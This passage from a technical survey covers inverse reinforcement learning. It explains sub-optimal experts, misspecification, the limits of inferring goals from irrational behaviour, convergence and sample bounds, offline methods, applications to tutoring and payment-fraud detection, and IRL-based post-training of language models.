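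*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes more than a ranking of experts. It assumes that one expert is optimal and that there is a known upper limit $\xi$ on how much reward each of the others loses. Suppose a professional driver always takes action 1 at a bend and an amateur always takes action 2, with rewards between 0 and 1. The professional's choice shows that $r_1\ge r_2$. If the amateur loses at most 0.2, then also $r_1-r_2\le0.2$, which removes 64 per cent of the remaining pairs of rewards. An amateur who copied the professional would remove none. The most informative amateurs are therefore those who drive differently and do almost as well. However, the limit never rules out $r_1=r_2$, so a constant reward always remains possible.

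*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* drops the optimal expert altogether. It keeps every reward under which each demonstrator $k$ loses no more than a declared amount $\epsilon_k$, so that each new demonstrator can only shrink the set. If $d^*$ is the unseen optimal expert's occupancy measure, the optimal expert's loss under any surviving reward is at most

$$\min_{(d,\epsilon)}\;\|d-d^*\|_1+\epsilon,$$

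where $(d,\epsilon)$ ranges over all weighted averages of the demonstrators' occupancy measures and declared losses. The bound is small if some mixture of them resembles optimal behaviour. A second result needs no resemblance, only that for every seriously wrong reward there is a demonstrator whose limit excludes it. The paper also constructs cases where maximum entropy IRL and a ranking method stay wrong by a fixed amount while this bound shrinks towards zero.

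All of this depends on the declared losses, and it's unclear where they would come from. Lap times could supply them for racing drivers, but then the researcher already knows much of the reward. The losses may also have to be tiny, because the paper scales rewards to add up to 1 over all states and actions. If the existing demonstrators cover 100 state-action pairs and a newcomer spends a fifth of the time outside them, the theorem guarantees a smaller set only when the newcomer's declared loss is below 0.002.

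### When the model of the expert is wrong

The results so far assume that the observer knows how the expert turns rewards into actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the observer's model of this process are harmless. They call an error harmless if the learned reward still ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or at least has the same optimal policies.

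Under either the Boltzmann or the causal entropy model, a wrong $\beta$ is the only error that passes the stricter test, because it only rescales the reward. The Boltzmann model passes the weaker test whenever the expert's most frequent action in each state is the optimal one. A model that assumes the expert is exactly optimal tolerates no error.

An incorrect value of $\beta$ rescales the inferred reward uniformly only if it is wrong by the same factor everywhere. Suppose a driver concentrates harder in the rain, so that $\beta$ is 2 on wet roads and 1 on dry ones. An observer who assumes $\beta=1$ throughout will conclude that the driver cares twice as much about everything when it rains.

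Assuming the wrong discount factor can reverse the preference an observer infers. Suppose stopping at a nearby garage is worth 1 to a driver, and a second garage is ten steps further on. With $\beta=1$, the driver picks the nearby one 62 per cent of the time, so the distant one's discounted value is 0.5 lower, at $1-0.5=0.5$. If the driver's discount factor is 0.9, the distant garage must be worth $0.5/0.9^{10}=1.43$ before discounting. An observer who assumes 0.99 infers a value of only $0.5/0.99^{10}=0.55$, and would wrongly predict that the driver would prefer the first garage if the two were side by side.

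The general formula shows how large such errors can get. If the expert's discount factor is $\gamma_1$ and the observer assumes $\gamma_2$, one reward that fits the behaviour is the true reward plus

$$(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V(s'),$$

where $V$ is the expert's own value function. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma_1=0.99$, the rewards alone can make values differ between states by up to 100. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor can then distort the reward by as much as its whole range.

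In 2022 Skalse and Abate proved that no standard model tolerates wrong transitions. None tolerates a wrong discount factor either, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. Skalse and Abate expected small errors to do little damage, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between rewards and found that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. These results are worst cases over a whole class of rewards. Restricting the class can remove the counterexamples, as their earlier paper notes, so a reward with a few well-chosen features may be safer than the theorems suggest.

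### Goals or irrationality

People also make systematic mistakes. A driver may resolve every morning not to stop at the motorway café, but stop every time. Because the Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, this habit counts as strong evidence that the driver values the café more than arriving early.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot learn both a person's biases and their goals from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly and looks for pairs $(p, R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$. Every reward belongs to such a pair, because some planner ignores its input and always returns $\pi$.

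Take a driver who always brakes for pedestrians. The following explanations all fit:

- The driver wants to avoid pedestrians and plans sensibly.
- The driver wants to hit pedestrians and always does the opposite of what would achieve it.
- The driver wants nothing and brakes regardless.
- The driver values the act of braking itself and never thinks ahead.

Watching the driver on other roads does not help, since a planner can act against the reward on every road. The rank condition avoids this problem only because it assumes the planner is known.

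Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the demonstrator's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner $p$ and reward $R$ by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any program that produces a sensible pair can also produce the policy by applying $p$ to $R$. A few more instructions turn the policy into an empty explanation, in which the demonstrator wants nothing and follows the policy regardless. Empty explanations are therefore always close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes only a few instructions, so a goal and its opposite are almost equally simple.

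They conjecture, with a less formal argument, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the empty ones, because it must specify the size of every human bias. "Close" also means within a constant that depends on the programming language. Under the usual simplicity prior, ten extra bits make an explanation about 1,000 times less likely, so a few instructions could matter. But the observer cannot tell from the behaviour which language to use.

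Armstrong and Mindermann do not rule out inferring goals. People regularly judge one another's goals and often agree, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. One such assumption is that the demonstrator follows a Boltzmann policy. A declared limit on the demonstrator's losses is a weaker assumption, but if the limit is tight, it still excludes the driver who wants to hit pedestrians and never does.

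*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews other researchers' attempts to make the assumptions more realistic. Evans and colleagues modelled people who discount the future inconsistently, which could explain the café example. Chan and colleagues (2021) tested many biases from psychology. They found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves, which is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems.

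Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data, separately from the reward, and met significant practical difficulties. One way to do this is to watch people pursue goals that the researcher has set. The researcher must then assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes when they pursue their own goals.

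## Convergence guarantees and learning from fixed data, 2020 to 2026

A researcher who has the right model of the expert must still find the reward that maximizes the likelihood. For a simulated robot, solving the decision problem for each new set of reward weights would take a full reinforcement learning run. Recent algorithms avoid most of that work, and some are proven to converge. Others learn from recordings alone, without a simulator.

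### One policy step per reward step

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, write likelihood IRL as one optimization problem inside another:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t)+H(\pi(s_t,\cdot))\big)\Big].$$

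The outer problem chooses the reward, and the inner problem finds the policy that maximizes that reward plus the entropy bonus $H$ from maximum causal entropy IRL. If MLIRL runs 100 value-iteration steps on the inner problem for each of 1,000 weight updates, it goes through all the states 100,000 times.

The 2022 algorithm improves the policy only once before it changes the reward. Iteration $k$ has four steps:

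1. Compute the soft Q-values $Q_k$ of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Set the new policy $\pi_{k+1}(s,a)$ proportional to $e^{Q_k(s,a)}$.
3. Draw one expert trajectory $\xi^E$, and let the new policy generate a trajectory $\xi$.
4. Update the weights to $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha\,[h(\xi^E)-h(\xi)]$, where $h$ adds up $\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)$ along a trajectory.

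For a linear reward, the last step is again demonstrated minus expected features, estimated from one trajectory of each kind.

The policy always lags behind the reward. Let $e_k$ be the largest resulting error in the Q-values. Zeng and colleagues show that

$$e_k\le\gamma e_{k-1}+2L\,\|\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}\|,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the Q-values change with the weights. If $\gamma=0.9$ and each reward update adds at most 0.01, the error settles at no more than $0.01/(1-0.9)=0.1$. Small reward steps therefore let the policy keep up.

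### What the proofs cover

If the algorithm runs for $K$ iterations with a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, so halving this average takes four times as many iterations. Zeng and colleagues prove that the outer problem is concave when the reward is linear, which means a zero gradient marks the global maximum. With a nonlinear reward, it may mark only a local peak.

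The proof assumes that the reward changes smoothly with its weights and that, under any policy, the starting state soon stops mattering. It also relies on the soft maximum, so it does not cover the 2011 algorithm, which uses a Boltzmann average and whose recursion may not converge.

A more serious assumption is that the first step computes the Q-values exactly. The robot experiments replace that calculation with a few updates of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* that the guarantee doesn't extend to this version. Their own algorithm makes one noisy update to the Q-values per reward step. They prove that it approaches a global optimum even when the reward is a neural network, if the network has two layers and is very wide. Each weight in such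 a network barely moves during training, so the reward is almost a linear function of the weights.

The number of steps in their bound grows as $\epsilon^{-8}$, so making the error ten times smaller can take up to 100 million times as many steps. Their analysis also assumes a finite set of actions, but the simulated robots they test have continuous ones. Several rewards can explain the same behaviour, and a global optimum can be any of them.

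A separate group, Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), studied general two-level problems in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, with applications including inverse reinforcement learning and the training of text models. They count every sample from the environment, including those used to estimate values. To reduce the squared gradient to $\epsilon$, their algorithm needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples if the entropy bonus stays fixed and $\epsilon^{-10}$ if it fades to zero. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore multiplies the samples by 8 in the first case and by about 1,000 in the second. Likelihood IRL keeps the bonus as part of its model of the expert, so the $\epsilon^{-3}$ figure is the relevant one.

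### Scores on simulated robots

Zeng and colleagues tested their algorithm on five simulated robots, using one expert trajectory for each. They tried a reward that depends only on the state and one that also depends on the action. The table gives the true reward collected, averaged over six runs. IQ-Learn first fits Q-values, then computes the reward from them. f-IRL learns a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state.

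| Robot | Copying actions | GAIL | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | New method, state only | New method, state and action | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 2,816 | 2,981 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-cheetah | −2 | 3,302 | 4,176 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 1,113 | 3,961 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 1,154 | 4,363 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
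| Humanoid | 78 | 3,016 | 5,227 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

For each robot, the better of the two versions beats f-IRL, but by more than 3 per cent only on the ant. Neither version beats f-IRL on every robot. The main advantages over f-IRL are therefore the convergence proof and the freedom to include actions in the reward.

They also learned a state-only reward from one simulated ant and used it to train a disabled ant, which moves differently. The disabled ant scored 188, compared with 156 using the reward learned by f-IRL, 130 using adversarial IRL's and $-1$ using IQ-Learn's. Training on the true reward gave a score of 320, so the learned reward achieved 59 per cent of that.

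### How many demonstrations are enough

An optimizer can converge perfectly and still return poor weights if there are too few demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound this error for linear rewards. Let $\theta_*$ be the weights that unlimited data would give, $\hat\theta$ the estimate from $n$ trajectories, and $\mathsf H$ the curvature of the objective at $\theta_*$. For large enough $n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

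$$(\hat\theta-\theta_*)^\top\mathsf H\,(\hat\theta-\theta_*)\;\le\; C\left(\frac{d_*\log(1/\delta)}{n}+\frac{B^2\log^2(1/\delta)}{\lambda\, n^2}\right).$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $B$ bounds the total features of a trajectory, and $\lambda$ is the smallest curvature in any direction. The *effective dimension* $d_*$ equals the number of weights when $\beta=1$, outcomes are certain and the expert fits the model. Unlike the bound in Vroman's thesis, the result also covers the learned policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the learned policy's trajectories differ from the expert's, approaches its lowest possible value at the same $1/n$ rate.

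"Fast" refers to squared error. The error in the weights shrinks at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many trajectories. This bound on how well IRL imitates the expert shrinks as $1/n$, whereas earlier bounds shrank only as $1/\sqrt n$.

Weighting the error by the curvature matrix can also make a large error in the reward weight look small. A driver who changes lane three times in four has $\theta=1.10$, and after 1,000 recorded decisions the standard error of that weight is about 0.07. For a driver who changes lane 99 times in 100, it is 0.32. The weighted error in the bound is the same for both, because at 99 per cent a change in the weight hardly affects behaviour. The larger standard error therefore matters for comparing the drivers' preferences, but not for imitating the second driver.

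The theorem requires bounded features and weights, trajectories of fixed length, known transitions, and features that all affect behaviour in distinguishable ways. It does not require the demonstrations to cover every state, or the expert to follow the model exactly. If the expert does not, $\theta_*$ is the best approximation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound: when outcomes are certain and the model is correct, no estimator can improve on the rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

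The upper bound applies to the feature-matching form of IRL. As in the level-crossing example, this form can differ from maximum likelihood on a finite record unless all outcomes, including the starting state, are certain. The two methods can even push a weight in opposite directions. Suppose a driver can leave the motorway for a reward of 0 or continue. Half the time, continuing leads to a slow car, where changing lane is worth $\theta$ and staying behind is worth 0. Otherwise the road is clear and the trip ends with a reward of 0. In the only recording, the driver continued and found the road clear.

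With no discounting and $\theta=0$, the likelihood gradient is $+0.10$, because a valuable lane change would help explain why the driver continued. The feature-matching gradient is $-0.15$, because the model predicts 0.15 lane changes and the record contains none. The 2022 algorithm uses the feature-matching gradient, so it doesn't strictly maximize the likelihood on a small record with random outcomes.

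Feature matching remains a convex problem even when outcomes are random, so any local optimum is also global. Maximizing the likelihood is generally no longer convex in that case, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect it to need fewer demonstrations. They leave open whether any algorithm can be both easy to compute and as accurate as the data allow.

### Learning without trying anything out

The methods so far require either known transitions or a simulator for testing policies. A hospital cannot try out treatments on patients to see which reward explains its doctors' decisions. With fixed data, the inner problem still requires comparing the expert's actions with alternatives the expert never took, whose outcomes the data don't include.

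An error in the learned transition model about such an alternative becomes an error in the reward. Suppose a driver uses the verge at one opportunity in 20, so that its value is 2.94 below that of staying in lane, and the only reason is that the driver dislikes it. If the model wrongly predicts that using the verge saves time worth 2, the fitted reward for using it is $-4.94$ instead of $-2.94$, to compensate for the predicted saving.

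Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, reduce such errors with a penalty for uncertainty. Their method, *offline ML-IRL*, uses the expert's demonstrations and a larger set of recorded transitions, which may come from less skilled behaviour. It first trains several neural networks to predict the next state, each giving a bell curve. It then alternates policy and reward steps as the 2022 algorithm does, but inside the learned model and with

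$$r_\theta(s,a)+U(s,a)$$

in place of the reward. In one version, $U(s,a)$ is minus the largest spread that any of the networks predicts.

In the verge example, a penalty of $U=-2$ would cancel the model's error, and the fitted reward would be the correct $-2.94$. A penalty of $-5$ would give a reward of $+0.06$, so the driver would appear not to mind the verge. The method treats the expert as if they shared the researcher's uncertainty, but a driver may know exactly what the verge is like. The size of the penalty therefore affects the inferred preferences as well as the safety of the learned policy.

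Zeng and colleagues show that the algorithm doesn't need an accurate model everywhere. If $\hat L$ is the objective it maximizes, $P$ the true transitions and $\hat P$ the learned ones, the difference from the likelihood is

$$L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big)V_\theta(s')\Big].$$

The average includes only transitions from states and actions the expert visits. The algorithm approaches a point of zero gradient at the same $1/\sqrt K$ rate as before. For linear rewards and enough transitions, that point nearly maximizes $L$. But $L$ includes the learned model and the penalty, so the estimate of $+0.06$ in the verge example with $U=-5$ would satisfy the theorem.

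The experiments used three simulated robots and 5,000 expert demonstrations. The transitions came from D4RL, a public benchmark. Its "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, its "replay" data were collected while that policy was being trained, and its "medium-expert" data combine medium and expert data. ValueDICE imitates the expert without a transition model, while CLARE, another offline IRL method, learns one. Scores are average true rewards over six runs.

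| Robot | Offline ML-IRL, medium | Offline ML-IRL, replay | Offline ML-IRL, medium-expert | Copying actions | ValueDICE | CLARE, range | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,453 | 3,046 | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 2,888–3,350 | 3,512 |
| Half-cheetah | 7,641 | 9,237 | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 437–841 | 12,175 |
| Walker | 3,989 | 3,995 | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 237–959 | 5,384 |

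Offline ML-IRL scored highest on all six half-cheetah and walker datasets, but at least one rival outscored it on each of the three hopper datasets. Part of its lead over copying and ValueDICE may come from the extra transitions, since those two methods learned only from the demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues write that Offline ML-IRL nearly matches the expert on medium-expert data, which is fair for the hopper (95 per cent) and half-cheetah (92 per cent) but not for the walker (78 per cent).

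They also used a reward learned from medium-expert data to label the replay transitions, then trained a new policy on them. This policy performed about as well as one learned directly from the replay data. The robot and its physics were the same in both datasets, so this is a weaker test of transfer than the disabled ant.

### Avoiding a transition model

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, fit the Q-values directly. They look for Q-values that make the recorded actions probable, and penalize violations of the equation linking each Q-value to the value of the next state. The method uses observed next states in place of transition probabilities. Under their assumptions, gradient steps converge to the global optimum even for nonlinear rewards, whereas offline ML-IRL has that guarantee only for linear ones. In simulated versions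 of Rust's bus-engine problem, including one with a very large state space, the method matched or beat existing estimators.

The method singles out one reward by using the economists' rule from the two-lane example, which requires the researcher to know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. If the assumed anchor rewards are wrong, more data will not correct the resulting errors in the other rewards.

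*BiCQL-ML* also works without a transition model, and without a separate policy. Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, builds it on conservative Q-learning, which lowers the Q-values of actions missing from the data. For each recorded move from $s$ to $s'$, it fits the Q-values by minimizing

$$\tfrac12\big[Q(s,a)-r_\theta(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big]^2+\alpha\big[V(s)-Q(s,a)\big],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}.$$

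It then holds the Q-values fixed and trains the reward to predict $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$. Park notes that this second step can't train the reward by maximizing the likelihood, because the likelihood no longer depends on the reward once the Q-values are fixed.

The penalty contains the likelihood instead, since $V(s)-Q(s,a)$ is the negative log probability of the recorded action. In the example with three lane changes in four decisions and $\alpha=1$, the reward for changing lane exceeds the reward for staying by 0.58 after one round and 0.85 after two, then approaches the maximum likelihood answer of 1.10.

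However, the penalty covers every recorded action, not just the expert's. If the data also include equally many decisions from a novice who changes lane only one time in four, the combined record is evenly split and the inferred preference stays at zero. Penalizing every action is harmless if all the data come from the expert, but offline IRL often has to use mixed data. Park's convergence proof also assumes that each round brings any two candidate rewards closer together, which is most of what the proof needs to establish.

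Park compared BiCQL-ML with copying, ValueDICE and an adversarial method on four simulated robots, and reports the results as learning curves. With one expert trajectory, BiCQL-ML did best on three robots, and ValueDICE was slightly ahead on the half-cheetah. With ten trajectories, ValueDICE came close to BiCQL-ML on several robots. Park obtained these scores by using soft actor-critic to train a policy on the learned reward in the simulator, so they show how useful the reward is when a simulator is available, but not how well a fully offline system would perform. Park did not compare BiCQL-ML with offline ML-IRL.

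### Grouping experts from fixed records

In *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020) cluster experts without using a simulator or solving the decision problem. They use the fact that a small change cannot raise the total reward of a policy that is already the best of its kind. They fit a policy with adjustable parameters to each expert's actions, estimate from the trajectories how each parameter affects each feature, and look for reward weights that make these effects cancel.

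Suppose that overtaking slightly more readily would add 2 to a driver's time saved and subtract 6 from smoothness. The driver has no reason to change if $2\theta_1=6\theta_2$, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights on time and smoothness. If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, they are 0.75 for time and 0.25 for smoothness. Suppose a second parameter, following distance, has estimated effects of 6 and $-2$, which imply the opposite weights. An older method that treats both estimates as equally reliable gives weights of 0.5 each. Ramponi and colleagues account for uncertainty in the estimates, so if the standard error for the second parameter is three times that for the first, the weights become 0.70 and 0.30.

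Their likelihood is therefore the probability of the estimated effects, not of the actions. EM uses it to compute responsibilities and refit each cluster's weights, much as in the 2011 algorithm. The researcher has to supply the number of clusters, the sign of each feature and, unlike with the 2011 algorithm, which expert produced each trajectory.

In a test with puddles, one expert walked straight through them and three took different routes around them. The new method grouped the experts more accurately than EM with MLIRL and took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, compared with 61 to 93. The grid was continuous, so MLIRL had to use a coarse version of the actions, which may have reduced its accuracy. The new method got the reward weights wrong when it used the trajectories of only one expert who avoided the puddles, but got them right when it added those of a second who took another route.

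Ramponi and colleagues then studied 14 Twitter accounts and the 468,304 tweets posted by the people they followed. For each tweet, the user's choice was whether to repost it. With three clusters, one group of four accounts had a weight of 0.78 on a tweet's popularity. The four were a bot, a company and two human-resources managers, which is some independent support for the grouping because account type was not an input. But the data did not record which tweets each user saw. The researchers assumed a 1 per cent chance of seeing each one, so many of the decisions not to repost are simulated.

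### Students, patients and payment fraud

When the true reward is unknown, researchers often judge a method by how well it predicts decisions left out of its training data. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam studies students who choose whether to solve the next problem themselves, study a worked solution or complete a partly worked one. The method combines EM with energy-based distribution matching (EDM), which learns a policy from fixed records. It uses more than 140 continuous features and only 53 demonstrations, all from students who had learned a lot.

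The clustered version predicted students' choices better than four other apprenticeship methods and two reinforcement learning policies, including for students from later terms. The scores included AUC, the probability that a model ranks a case where the student took an action above one where the student did not. Islam also used three sets of hospital records to test a version that lets goals change within a trajectory, and this version predicted best. Adding records of weaker decisions made predictions worse unless the method accounted for the quality of those decisions.

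A classroom trial provides stronger evidence that a learned policy is useful. Students chose their own problem types, and an EDM policy intervened only when its choice differed from theirs. These students scored higher on the final test than students whose problem types were assigned without adaptive guidance. After adjustment for earlier scores, they also did better than students under a conservative Q-learning policy, which was trained on far more data and overrode students more than twice as often. The trial used EDM without grouping students by reward, so it doesn't show that such groups correspond to real differences in what students want.

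In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) fit one linear reward to records of payment fraud at Ant International. Some features combine an action with the response to the previous payment, such as switching cards on the same device after a rejection, so the reward can depend on context while each weight stays easy to interpret. They use the learned policy to generate artificial fraud and train a detector on it. This improved the detector more than other ways of generating examples did, and A/B tests on a live system also showed a benefit.

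A better detector shows that the artificial payments are useful, but the learned reward may account for only part of the improvement. The system proposes many of its candidate payments by copying changes seen in real fraud, so they could look realistic even if the learned reward were poor. Replacing the learned reward with a random one, while keeping the same candidates, would measure how much the learned reward contributes.

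A more direct test of a reward is to fit it to behaviour from before a change in circumstances, then use it to predict behaviour afterwards. For example, a tutoring system might shorten the time allowed for each problem, or a payment company might change its rules for rejecting cards. Rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well, like the four in the two-lane example, can predict different behaviour after such a change.

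## Rewards for language models, 2024 to 2026

Learning from fixed records is difficult partly because the records don't show where other actions would have led. Text avoids this problem, because adding a given word to a text always produces the same longer text. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe a language model as a policy in a decision process that lacks only a reward. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or part of one. After "The color of the sky", the action "is" always leads to "The color of the sky is". A written answer is then a demonstration, and the expert is its author, who may be a person or another language model.

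### The training signal

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to make such answers probable. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it maximizes $\log\pi(y\mid x)$, the sum of the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. The method copies actions directly, without a reward.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, keep this objective but add a constraint, using the two-level form of likelihood IRL. The policy must be optimal for some reward $r(x,y)$, in the sense that it maximizes

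$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\frac1\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the model before this training, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. The solution is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y')}.$$

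This is a Boltzmann policy over whole answers, weighted by each answer's initial probability. The weight on the divergence is $1/\beta$ here, but papers on language models usually write it as $\beta$.

The log probability of a demonstrated answer is $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\beta r(x,y)-\log Z(x)$. The first term does not depend on the reward, and the derivative of $\log Z$ is $\beta$ times the average derivative of the reward over the model's own answers. The gradient is therefore

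$$\nabla_\theta L=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,\tilde y)\big],$$

where $y$ is the expert's answer and $\tilde y$ is an answer that the model writes to the same prompt. Each step raises the reward of the first and lowers that of the second. With a linear reward, this is demonstrated minus expected features once more. Both answers start from the same prompt and outcomes are certain, so matching features and maximizing the likelihood give the same gradient, unlike in the level-crossing example.

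### When the constraint makes a difference

If the reward can be any function, the constraint excludes nothing. Any policy $\pi$ that gives positive probability only to answers the reference model could write is optimal for the reward $\frac1\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Likelihood IRL then has the same best policy as supervised fine-tuning. The gradients also coincide. Substituting this reward into the training signal gives

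$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(\tilde y\mid x)\big],$$

and the second term averages to zero because the probabilities of all answers always sum to 1.

Likelihood IRL can give a different result from supervised fine-tuning when the reward is restricted. Li and colleagues consider three answers that are equally likely under the reference model, only one of which appears in the demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning eventually gives that answer a probability of 1. If the reward must lie between 0 and $R$, likelihood IRL gives the demonstrated answer a probability of $e^{\beta R}/(2+e^{\beta R})$, which is 79 per cent when $\beta R=2$. This probability approaches 1 as $R$ grows, so the other answers keep some probability only because the reward is bounded.

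A reward built on a few features, such as whether an answer warns of a danger, also lets demonstrations about ladders affect answers about bleach.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that a model trained to copy text accumulates errors as it writes, as a robot trained to copy demonstrations does as it acts, whereas IRL trains on text the model wrote itself. They also cite a recent result that supervised fine-tuning need not get worse on long answers if training minimizes its objective exactly. Real training never does, so any advantage IRL has on long answers may depend on how the two methods fall short of their optima.

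### Experiments with demonstrations alone

Li and colleagues tried two algorithms. One trains a separate reward model, and the other uses the log ratio of the current model's probabilities to the reference model's as the reward. The second algorithm's exact gradient is the same as that of supervised fine-tuning, but the practical version reuses answers from an older copy of the model for many steps and applies a logistic function that gives less weight to pairs the model already separates well.

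The logistic function can change the result. Suppose the reference model picks each of two answers half the time, while experts pick the first 75 per cent of the time. With a fixed reference and fresh samples, training settles on a model that picks the first answer 63 per cent of the time, not 75 per cent as the experts do. The algorithm therefore doesn't strictly maximize the likelihood.

The second algorithm raised the average score of a seven-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks from 59.48 to 61.03 in the best of four settings. The model had already had supervised fine-tuning. SPIN, an earlier method that trains a model to favour demonstrations over its own previous answers, reached essentially the same score, 61.02. With a smaller model, the second algorithm scored 37.69 and supervised fine-tuning scored 37.27. Both gains over supervised fine-tuning are small.

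A different test gives more reason to train on the model's own samples. Li and colleagues trained only on the preferred answers from pairs that people had compared. On new pairs, supervised fine-tuning gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one, while both reward-based algorithms did the reverse.

Zeng and colleagues report a larger benefit from a separate reward model. They started from a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, which scored 5.37 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. IRL raised the score to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two, while SPIN raised it to 6.16 after one round but lowered it to 3.29 after two. A second round of SPIN had helped in Li and colleagues' experiment, so the method does not always cause this collapse.

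Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restrict the reward by keeping it small. For each demonstrated token $a$ that turns text $s$ into $s'$, they minimize

$$-\log\pi(s,a)+\lambda\big[Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big]^2.$$

The term in brackets is the reward implied by the network's Q-values, and setting $\lambda=0$ gives supervised fine-tuning. As in the two-lane example, the policy leaves one value $V$ free in every state. If each prompt has one demonstrated answer, a network that could set these values separately for every text could remove the penalty without changing any token's probability. The penalty affects behaviour because a real network uses the same parameters for every text.

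They tested the method on T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and on a PaLM 2 model. It gave small improvements in summarization, translation and arithmetic, and the T5 models' answers became more varied. On the smallest sets of news summaries, models trained with ordinary fine-tuning got worse as training went on, but those trained with the new method did not. Each training update took 4 per cent longer than in ordinary fine-tuning on the smallest T5 model and 31 per cent longer on the largest.

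They also checked whether the learned rewards correlated with quality, using a version of the method that trained partly on the model's own samples. On summaries of Reddit posts, the rank correlation between the reward and word overlap with a reference summary was 0.64, compared with $-0.05$ for rewards extracted from supervised fine-tuning. The reward's correlation with the task score was 0.43 for translation and only 0.17 for arithmetic, where the score depends only on the final number. Word overlap measures similarity to a reference text, so the summary and translation results don't establish that readers would prefer high-reward answers.

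Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning and recover an implicit reward for each token from the fine-tuned model. Further training on this reward, measured relative to a baseline, made the model better at following instructions.

### PARED returns to hand-chosen features

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) replace the large reward network with a formula over eight properties of an answer. Their method, *PARED*, uses helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the shares of five automatically identified topics, and the answer's length. A logistic classifier learns to distinguish expert answers from the model's own, and the reward is the log of the classifier's probability that an expert wrote the answer.

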